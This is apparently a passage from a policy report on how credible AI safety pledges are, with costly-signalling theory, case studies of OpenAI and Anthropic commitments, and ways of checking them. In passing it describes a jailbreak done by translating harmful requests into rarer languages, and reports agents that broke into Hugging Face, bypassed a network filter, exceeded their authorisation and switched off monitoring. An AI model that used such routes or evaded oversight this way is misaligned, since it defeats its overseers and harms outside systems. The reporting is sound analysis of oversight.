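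The table compares Britain's institute with those of two smaller countries, using figures from around 2025.

| | UK AI Security Institute | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Canadian AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public money | About £66 million a year | About S$10 million a year | C$50 million over five years |
| People | More than 100 technical staff | Researchers at a centre in Nanyang Technological University | A small office that mostly funds outside researchers |
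| Power to demand a model | None | None | None |
| Access to unreleased models | Yes, by agreement with developers | Best-known tests used released models | Joint tests used released models |
| Published evaluations | Many, including tests before release | Led joint tests in ten languages | Took part in joint tests |

Britain spends roughly eleven times as much as Singapore at the exchange rates of the time, but it also has more than eleven times as many people. Both countries spend a little under £1 per resident per year on their institutes. Canada, with a population well over half of Britain's, spends about 13 pence. Singapore's contribution therefore looks small only in absolute terms, while Canada's is small by either measure. (Canada also pays for a good deal of AI safety research outside its institute, so the comparison is a little unfair to it.)

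Funding an institute does not guarantee it access to developers' models, however. Bird & Bird's *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park* quotes the British institute's early ambition to have its tests ready for the models due in 2024. By that spring, most of the developers concerned had still not given it access. The institute and its American counterpart did jointly test new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release in late 2024. By then Britain had spent heavily on people the developers wanted to hear from, which probably helped more than any declaration. But the developers gave access voluntarily and can withdraw it, and none of the three governments gave its institute the legal power to require it.

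Ranking states by the declarations they sign can place those that commit more resources to AI safety below those that commit fewer. Britain declined to sign the Paris statement but has the best-funded institute of the three, while dozens of governments that signed it have no institute.

### What a small state can usefully add

Ministers in small countries could fairly object to this comparison, since a signature may seem to be all they can offer. A country of five million people can't hire a hundred specialists away from AI companies, and no developer will delay a release for it. The objection holds for testing the most dangerous capabilities of the newest models, which takes money, secure computers and privileged access, but some useful work needs none of these.

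Testing in a local language is the best example. In 2023, researchers at Brown University used an ordinary online translator to put harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 refused nearly all of the requests in English but gave useful answers to 79% of them in at least one of the less common languages. OpenAI has since replaced that model, but the weakness can come back whenever a developer trains its safeguards mainly in English.

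In 2025 Singapore's institute led a joint exercise on the same problem with partners including Japan, Kenya and South Korea. They tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Malay, Farsi and Telugu, using more than 6,000 translated prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round the safeguards. Both an AI system and human speakers graded the answers. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI grader varied by language. Even a country with a large testing budget would therefore still need people who speak the language well, and Kenya has more Kiswahili speakers than Britain does. The partners also didn't need a developer's permission, because anyone could download the models.

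One way to judge a contribution is to ask whether the joint effort would lose anything if the country withdrew. Without Kenya, the partners would have struggled to test Kiswahili properly, whereas losing one of the 61 countries that signed the Paris statement would only have shortened the list. Kenya's work also differs from a typical token contribution to peacekeeping, where a country sends a few soldiers whom the mission could easily do without.

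Small states could also host inspections, though in AI this is still only a proposal. There is a precedent in nuclear testing, where the organisation that monitors for banned explosions relies on 337 stations and laboratories in 89 countries, including Cape Verde and the Cook Islands. Neither could build a bomb or stop anyone else from testing one, but the network needs sensors spread across the oceans, and both are island countries. A small country with large data centres could similarly let outside inspectors check what runs on the chips there. It would be giving up more than it would by just signing a declaration, because customers who dislike inspection might leave.

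Sending staff is cheaper. After Bletchley, some 30 countries, including Rwanda, Chile and the Philippines, nominated experts to advise on Bengio's scientific report. An advisory seat may involve little work, so the number of nominees is no better than the number of signatures as a measure of commitment. A government contributes more by seconding one good engineer to a larger institute for two years, as long as the engineer runs tests and doesn't just attend meetings. The country also gets back someone who knows how to examine a dangerous model, which it will need if it wants to check a developer's claims itself.

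## What a pledge costs to make, to fake and to break

A signature on a safety pledge is evidence that a developer is careful only if careless developers are less likely to sign than careful ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that signing brings any developer goodwill worth 10 and uses staff time worth 1. Every developer gains 9 by signing, so they all sign, and the list of signatories doesn't help an outsider tell the careful developers from the careless ones.

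Suppose signing a pledge is worth 10 to any developer, and the pledge requires three months of safety tests before each release. A careful developer already runs most of these tests, so signing costs it 4. A careless one would have to hire a testing team and delay its products, which would cost it 14. The careful developer gains 6 by signing and the careless one would lose 4, so only careful developers sign, which makes the pledge a costly signal.

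A pledge helps distinguish careful developers from careless ones if it would be costly for a careless developer. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that a credible signal between states has to be costly to a dishonest sender, but not necessarily to an honest one. A developer's large sacrifice therefore proves little if a careless rival would have made it too. A developer with well-kept safety records, however, might prove a lot by opening them to inspectors, even though it would lose almost nothing by doing so.

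Whether a pledge sorts developers also depends on the benefit of signing, which in the example must be between 4 and 14. If a summit host makes the list prestigious enough to raise that benefit to 16, the careless developer gains 2 by signing and the list stops being informative. Adding prestige without adding duties therefore brings more signatures but makes each one weaker evidence that the developer is careful.

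Yoder also argues that promises of restraint are harder to make credible than threats. A state that is willing to fight can often make a credible threat without giving anything up, while a peaceful state usually has to lower its guard to prove it is peaceful. Careful AI developers have a similar problem, because a long pause gives rivals time to catch up, whatever its motive. If a careful developer would lose 11 units by pledging to pause and a careless one would lose 14, neither has reason to pledge for a benefit of 10.

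Many people would benefit from a pledge that did separate careful developers from careless ones. Brundage's *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* includes competitors among them, since a company that knows its rivals are taking precautions has less reason to cut corners to keep up.

### How far a signature should move a reader

Real pledges rarely separate careful developers from careless ones perfectly, so a signature can only change the probability that a developer is careful. In a group of 100 developers, for example, 30 might be careful. If 90% of the careful developers and 80% of the careless ones sign, the list has 27 careful signatories and 56 careless ones. A given signatory then has a 27 in 83 chance of being careful, or about 33%, which is barely above the 30% a reader would have assumed without the list. If only 10% of the careless developers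 sign, there are 27 careful signatories and 7 careless ones, and the chance rises to about 79%.

| Invented example, starting from 30% careful | 90% of careful and 80% of careless sign | 90% of careful and 10% of careless sign |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a signatory is careful | 33% | 79% |
| Chance that a non-signatory is careful | 18% | 5% |

The share of careful developers that sign is the same in both columns, so the difference in how informative the pledges are comes from the irresponsible companies. A pledge is more informative when fewer of them sign it.

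In the first column, a signature raises the estimate by about 3 points and a refusal lowers it by 12. But the example assumes that careful developers rarely refuse. A refusal should be read differently if the company thought the text was too weak, as Britain said of the Paris statement.

Nobody knows the true percentages for any AI pledge, but a reader can estimate roughly how many careless companies would have signed the same text. Most of them would probably have signed a pledge with no deadline and no duty to report.

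### Four kinds of costly signal

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, the political scientist James Fearon (1997) described two kinds of costly signal that a government can send. Its leaders can *tie their hands*, so that they suffer a penalty only if they fail to follow through, or they can *sink costs* by spending money up front, as when they mobilise troops. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that these signals differ in when the sender bears the loss and in whether keeping its word affects that loss. These two differences allow four combinations, so he added the two that were missing.

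| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Does keeping its word change the cost? | An AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public promise to test every model before release |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | A grant to outside safety researchers |
| Instalment costs | Later, often in stages | No | Hosting outside evaluators year after year |
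| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, it recovers some or all of the cost by keeping its word | Building tools that make the promised tests cheaper to run |

Most AI safety pledges tie hands. CSET's example is public commitments to test and evaluate models. The penalty for breaking such a pledge is usually an *audience cost*, the loss of trust among voters, customers, staff or partners when someone breaks a public promise. An honest developer may like such pledges because it faces no penalty as long as it keeps its promise. In Fearon's model, too, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, and they never bluff with either method. Fearon acknowledged that real leaders do not always behave this way and left the reason an open question.

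Sunk costs don't depend on anyone's later honesty, but they can be too small to mean much. OpenAI announced a grant of $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by Britain's AI Security Institute. The grant is useful to the researchers who receive it, but it is weak evidence of OpenAI's priorities because it equals only a little over three hours of the company's revenue. OpenAI's annualised revenue was more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026).

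CSET's examples of instalment costs include continuing verification of AI systems and accounts of how data centres use their chips. Quek distinguishes instalment costs that the sender can't escape from those it can stop incurring, which need some other penalty behind them. Anthropic's hosting of METR's staff is of the second kind, because the company could send the evaluators home. The public promise of permanent access would make that embarrassing.

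Reducible costs are the least familiar of the four. Quek compares them to packing a suitcase before threatening to move out, which makes the threat easier to believe because part of the work of leaving is already done. CSET's example is investment in more *interpretable* models, whose inner workings people can examine. A developer that has paid for this research can spend less to keep a promise to check its models, and the research loses some of its value to the developer if it breaks that promise.

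A single pledge often combines several of these costs. Quek's example is an American nuclear base abroad, where construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an instalment cost. Someone judging an AI pledge can separate its costs in the same way, and may find that the only one is embarrassment.

### Whether audiences notice the cost

The theory assumes that people who receive a costly signal understand it as the sender intends. In *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, Quek (2016) tested this in three experiments, randomly giving some senders a stronger reason than others to fight over the stake. These senders were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts. But receivers were equally likely to back down with or without the costly signal, contrary to what the senders expected. In two of the games, Quek had set the cost so that, in theory, only committed senders would pay it, which should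 have made the signal completely convincing.

He later ran four survey experiments, one for each kind of cost, on 1,707 American adults. Participants read that Country X was threatening war unless Country Z withdrew from some territory, and that X's signal carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

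| Kind of signal | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Only reducible costs raised credibility at both low and high levels. Signals with low sunk, tied-hands or instalment costs were rated slightly less credible than free ones, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Quek suggests that people may take a weak signal as evidence that the sender was unwilling to bear the cost of a stronger one. High sunk and tied-hands costs raised credibility, but the increase for high instalment costs was not statistically significant, perhaps because people discount costs that the sender has yet to incur.

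Comparisons within a row of the table are safer than comparisons between rows. The four free signals had the same cost, yet their ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording of the scenarios must have affected the answers.

Other researchers have found more responsive audiences. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* reports a survey experiment on members of the Israeli parliament, in which both of Fearon's original mechanisms changed how legislators and the public judged a country's resolve. How credible the legislators found the signals varied with their general views on foreign policy rather than their military or political experience. By analogy, an official who already distrusts AI companies might discount a gesture that impresses a colleague.

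These studies all concern threats between countries, but a safety pledge is closer to a gesture of peace. *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans, found that people took the mobilisation of a small part of an army as a credible sign of hostility but did not take the removal of even a large part as a sign of goodwill. If the public treats AI companies the same way, a careful developer may pay for an expensive precaution and get little credit for it. In the opening example, its benefit from signing might shrink from 10 to 3. It would then stop signing too, and outsiders would lose the signal.

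### When breaking a pledge pays

A purely self-interested developer will keep a pledge as long as the gain from breaking it is smaller than the chance of detection multiplied by the loss if caught. The fines in the earlier free-rider example followed this rule, and damage to a developer's reputation can take the place of a fine.

Suppose a large developer could gain 20 by skipping its promised tests and releasing a model a month early. If outsiders would find out half the time and the developer would lose 60 in the scandal, its expected loss is 30, so it runs the tests. If they would find out only a quarter of the time, the expected loss falls to 15, and the developer would do better to skip the tests.

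A little-known developer may break the same pledge for a much smaller gain. Say it would gain only 5 by breaking the pledge and lose 8 in a scandal. With an even chance of detection, its expected loss is 4, so it does better by breaking the pledge. The loss is small because few customers chose the company for its safety record and few recruits have heard of its promise. Journalists also have less reason to write about it, which lowers the chance of detection. Six small signatories still had no published framework ten months after the Seoul deadline, and none of them seems to have suffered much for it. A small company that depends on one powerful partner is an exception. If G42 had broken its agreement with Washington, it could have lost its supply of American chips, a much larger loss than bad publicity.

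Even when a breach is detected, a company will be punished only if its audience agrees that it broke its promise and minds that it did. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a large lead in AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking such a promise if the country seemed to benefit. A company's customers may be just as forgiving when a broken safety promise brings them a better model sooner.

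Two of the difficulties that Patell and Guest describe apply almost unchanged to companies. Their "power shift" problem is that the gain from breaking a promise can outgrow the penalty. A penalty of 30 is enough to deter an early release worth 20, but not one worth 200 after the market has grown. Their "type shift" problem is that whoever made the promise can change, because new people take over or the old ones change their minds. A pledge may have been sincere when it was made and still be a poor guide to what the company will do three years later.

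### OpenAI's fifth of its computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, would lead it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI promised the problem "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). Compute means processing power, mostly from specialised chips. AI companies compete with each other for it, as do teams within each company, so a fifth of what OpenAI had secured was a serious offer.

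The team received far less than the promised fifth of OpenAI's computing power in its regular quarterly budget, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work who spoke to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. They said OpenAI's leaders also routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips. The team published research on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, ten months after the announcement, and the company disbanded the team of about 25.

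Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Most said it worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Altman returned within days. Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. If most of the sources are right, this is close to a type shift, because the team lost its advocate before anyone decided to abandon the promise.

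It is hard to show that OpenAI broke its pledge. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of four years, or 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. The 20% was also a share of only the compute that the company had secured by July 2023. For example, if OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and doubled its supply annually, 5 units a year would be 5% of the total at first but only about 0.6% by the fourth year. Since the four years end in July 2027, the company could also say that most of the compute was still to come.

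OpenAI later described the promise more broadly. In the summer of 2024, a group of senators asked what the company was doing to honour it, or what percentage it was actually spending (Office of Senator Schatz, *Letter to OpenAI*). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would continue to uphold the promise, now described as 20% for "safety-related research" (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*, 2024). Altman wrote on 1 August that it covered "safety efforts across the entire company" (quoted in NDTV, *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*).

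The original announcement gives this reading some support, because OpenAI called the new team only its "chief" bet and expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI pledged the 20% to superintelligence alignment, and it described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work on the safety of current products, such as reducing misuse and bias. If that existing work counts towards the 20%, part of the pledge adds nothing new.

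OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions about the refused requests. After Leike's resignation, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they wanted to rely much more on testing models under development than on theoretical work about future ones. This view is respectable and may be correct, but it differs from the plan OpenAI had used to recruit people and reassure the public.

The main consequence that outsiders can see is that staff left. Leike wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher, said he had gradually lost trust in the leadership. Fortune (2024) named eight further departures that August, including a co-founder, John Schulman, though some of these people may have left for other reasons. The episode returned to the news two years later. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s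 trustworthiness* (2026) summarised an article in which people close to Altman questioned whether he could be trusted. According to gentic.news, a less established outlet, that article's sources put the team's real share of compute at 1–2%.

Customers were less troubled, probably because they had never heard of the promise. Sherwood News reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025. Those figures show no obvious commercial penalty, though revenue might have grown even faster without the scandal.

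### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said it would pause training more powerful models if its safety measures had not kept up with them. This was one of the few promises by any developer to stop under stated conditions even if nobody else did. The company removed it in a rewritten policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) reported that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

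Anthropic cited competition as its reason, arguing that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would carry on and set the pace, and the world might be no safer. This argument is strong, and it follows from treating safety as a public good. But rivals already existed in 2023, when the company made the promise. In a commercial version of the power shift problem, a pause would have cost far more by 2026, because the models earned much more money and were closer to the dangers that the policy described.

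The new condition also narrows the pledge more than it seems. Amodei himself has said that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a lead of that size isn't "significant", the duty to pause may seldom apply.

Whether Anthropic "broke" its promise depends partly on what counts as breaking it. It changed a published policy openly, and there is no public evidence that it had reached the point where the old version required a pause. Because the company could change the policy before that point, the promise was easy to fake, even if Anthropic was entirely sincere. A careless company could have published the same policy in 2023, used it to attract conscientious recruits for more than two years, and rewritten it before having to pause. A clause requiring a year's notice before any weakening would have made that strategy much less attractive.

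The commercial penalty is again hard to detect. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) put the company's annualised revenue above $65 billion by the end of July, five months after the change. Customers were buying a capable model, and few are likely to have read the policy.

Anthropic has also paused or delayed some work since then, even without the old promise. In August it halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended riskier training exercises for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and in November it postponed training its next model. Its conduct may have changed less than its wording. But under the old policy, outsiders could at least name a condition that obliged the company to stop, and could complain if it didn't. The decision now depends much more on how the company judges its rivals.

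### OpenAI's pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI paused some of its own work several times in the summer and autumn of 2026. The first pauses came after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported a two-week suspension of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepared the company's latest models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Six days later, it began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship.

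A wider pause followed in late September. OpenAI said it would stop all other training, evaluation and tool-using work with its most capable models, and would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traced the pause to 20 September, when an agent in training bypassed a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) connected it to incidents earlier in the summer.

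Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

These were acts more than promises. OpenAI can't recover the lost training time, and it makes no sales from the model it withheld. The only pledge it can break is the one about resuming, and it can meet that at any time by declaring itself confident.

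A careless developer would also have had good reasons to pause. After such a public break-in, selling an agent that went beyond its instructions would have invited lawsuits and angry customers. Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the breach, and on 30 September an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the industry, as Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). To use invented figures again, suppose that 95% of careful developers and 60% of careless ones would have paused in these circumstances. A reader who had put the chance that the developer was careful at 30% should raise it only to about 40% because of the pause, then lower it to account for the failures that made the pause necessary.

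The pauses are also easier to fake than the shelved release. Nobody outside a company can see whether it has stopped an internal training run, so a careless developer could announce a pause and carry on. Customers can see that GPT-6.1 Astra has not been released, although only OpenAI knows whether it would have been ready in October anyway.

Holding back does not appear to have scared investors away from OpenAI. The day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) described plans to raise money at well above March's $852 billion valuation. OpenAI was seeking the higher valuation, and investors may not have agreed to it.

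The table compares these cases with a signature on a general pledge that has no deadline, no reporting duty and no penalty.

| Case | What the signatory promised or gave up | What it would cost a careless developer to copy | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare signature | A statement of support | Almost nothing | Usually nothing, because outsiders have no shortfall to point to |
| OpenAI's compute promise, 2023 | A fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, over four years | Little at first, with no agreed way of counting and no deadline before 2027 | The team reportedly got far less; researchers left and senators asked questions, while revenue grew |
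| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026 | To stop training stronger models if safeguards fell behind | Little while the danger was distant, since the company could revise the policy | Anthropic removed the promise, citing its rivals; revenue kept growing |
| OpenAI's pauses and shelved release, 2026 | Weeks of training and an October product | The same lost time and sales if it really stopped; little if it only announced a pause | OpenAI sought new funding at a higher valuation, while official inquiries went on |

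## Who checks a pledge, and what follows a breach

A developer faces few consequences for breaking a safety pledge unless somebody finds out, so it matters a lot who checks. The table lists six kinds of checking, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Who checks | What they can catch | What they tend to miss | How a developer can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, in its own reports | Failures it has noticed | Failures it hasn't noticed | Leave out bad results |
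| Anyone who reads its safety framework | Missing thresholds, and public conduct that contradicts the text | Whether staff follow it | Write vaguely, or revise the text before a duty applies |
| Outside graders | Differences between companies | Most of what companies don't publish | Publish documents that match the grading scheme |
| An auditor the developer chooses and pays | Errors in whatever it gets to see | Questions outside its contract | Choose a friendly auditor and a narrow scope |
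| Evaluators placed inside the company | Unreported incidents, and gaps between policy and practice | Records they can't open or don't have time to read | Limit their access to staff and files |
| A regulator with legal powers | Anything it can demand and has the staff to examine | Developers below its size thresholds | Stay below the threshold |

The order is approximate. A regulator without technical staff could learn less than a good evaluator working on site, though only the regulator can seek a fine.

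### Self-reports and published frameworks

Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei wrote in September 2026 that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) cited this as an admission that a long report isn't necessarily complete.

Companies sometimes report things that embarrass them. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, and California's attorney general later used this against it, as Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported. The disclosure counts in OpenAI's favour, but if agents can disable the monitors, the company's records may be incomplete, and so may even an honest report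 based on them.

A published safety framework gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to, but they still have to notice when it changes. When Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise about defining its fourth safety level, the version history on its website didn't flag the removal. Obsolete acknowledged in a correction that a marked-up PDF linked from the same page did discuss it. Readers should therefore compare the versions themselves rather than rely on the company's list of changes.

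A framework can also leave the final decision to the people it is meant to restrain. The Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. It also found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. A company could follow such a framework fully and still release a model that its safety staff wanted to hold back.

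### Scorecards by outsiders

The institute's latest AI Safety Index, from July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. "Existential safety" covers a company's plans for keeping control of AI systems powerful enough to threaten humanity. The institute gathered public documents and answers to a company survey, and seven experts then graded each company from A to F in every domain. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so a reader can't tell whether the experts agreed on a C or were widely split.

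Anthropic scored highest in the 2026 AI Safety Index with 2.66 (C+), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 (C) and Google DeepMind with 2.01 (C), according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The letter grades make small differences look larger than they are. A C+ corresponds to 2.3 on the US grading scale, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02. The companies did worst on existential safety, where six of the nine received an F and none scored above a D+.

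Neither small size nor Chinese ownership determines a company's rank. Meta ranked fourth, followed by Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, and only xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The Independent reported that Chinese companies received the lowest grades in the previous edition, of December 2025, with Alibaba just behind DeepSeek. But the reviewers thought Z.ai's and Alibaba's grades largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. The two companies therefore earned part of their scores by obeying domestic law, and a foreign customer can infer little from that about what they would do voluntarily.

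The institute campaigns on large-scale AI risks, and a reader who thinks those risks are remote could reasonably weight the index differently. Companies can also game the index. The institute lists improvements that would raise each company's grade with "relatively modest effort", such as publishing a whistleblower protection policy. These steps are worthwhile, but a company could take several of them without testing its models any more carefully. eWeek adds that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model behaves.

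Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) helps run a different scorecard, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which uses 100 yes-or-no indicators of what a company discloses. In CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic earns the first point for disclosing that it gets training data from the public web, outside suppliers, paid contractors, users who opted in and data it generates itself. It earns the point whether or not the grader approves of these sources.

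The December 2025 edition of the index scored thirteen companies out of 100.

| Company | Score | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | DeepSeek | 32 |
| Writer | 72 | Meta | 31 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Alibaba | 26 |
| Anthropic | 46 | Mistral | 18 |
| Google | 41 | Midjourney | 14 |
| Amazon | 39 | xAI | 14 |
| OpenAI | 35 | | |

The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024, though the researchers had also changed the indicators and the list of companies. Writer and AI21 Labs disclosed about twice as much as OpenAI, though both are much smaller. Business customers often demand documentation, which may help explain why companies that sell mainly to them did well. The two indexes are better read side by side than averaged, because a company can be very open about a model that poses little danger, or do serious safety research while saying almost nothing about its training data.

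Both depend mostly on what companies choose to disclose, a weakness they share with Wang and colleagues' scores for the White House commitments. An auditor can at least ask for information that a company has not disclosed.

### Auditors whom the developer pays

In September 2026 Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, doing the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should embed with a developer while doing other significant business with it.

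This arrangement strains Anthropic's own standard. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold Anthropic's shares or depend on the company financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to lose Anthropic as a client without being threatened, an advantage over a small nonprofit that depends on one contract. But as a partner that sells services built on Claude, Accenture has a reason to want Claude to look safe.

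Financial auditing has faced the same conflict of interest. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work for the company. Enron collapsed in 2001 after years of misleading accounts. Congress then barred audit firms from selling many other services to companies they audit. It still let companies pay their auditors, but it created a public body to inspect the audit firms. The United States has no equivalent body for AI auditing.

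Payment matters less if the auditor can publish what it finds. According to CNA, Anthropic has created three tiers of outside evaluator. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, and only those in the third have access resembling an employee's. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that reviews Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, is in the lowest tier. Anthropic also lists freedom to publish without prior restrictions among its own conditions for evaluating frontier models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The lowest tier does not meet that condition.

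Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship. This is understandable, since a newcomer could reveal a trade secret without realising it, but approval distorts what the public sees. If an auditor does ten reviews and finds a serious problem in four, and the developer blocks two of those four reports, the public sees eight reports. Only 25% of them describe a serious problem, when the true share is 40%. If the auditor had to announce every review when it began, the public would at least know that two reports were missing.

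### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether models and their training processes are aligned with human intentions. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), evaluators would have desks, badges, company computers and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk teams, and could speak directly to employees. They would publish without the company's editorial control. Anthropic could redact sensitive information but couldn't remove a finding for being unfavourable.

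Sam Altman responded by promising that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-level access, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Days later, OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence".

The negotiations soon fell short of both promises. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Anthropic replied that the claim didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval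 over the full text of reports. By 8 October Anthropic had apparently softened its position, and a week later it announced its agreement with METR.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who, it said, had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. Whichever side is right, the dismissals could limit what evaluators learn, because they get much of their information from employees who are willing to talk, and Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

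On 16 November OpenAI announced its own programme with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, has the most detailed public terms. The table compares these terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, under a promise of ongoing access | Six people for four months |
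| Systems | Internal tools on a par with those of Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Employees | May talk to METR as they would to a colleague, except about excluded subjects | Pre-approved employees; Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports; anything learned in conversation needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
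| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance, which METR can dispute publicly | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo did secure one valuable right. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee has said, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such terms "meta-transparency" and treats them as essential to the agreement. They make it harder for OpenAI to conceal that it is withholding information, though readers still won't learn what that information is.

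The other three assignments are narrower than Altman's words suggested. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which OpenAI concedes in a footnote is less than METR had proposed. Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality of the company's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an inspector's.

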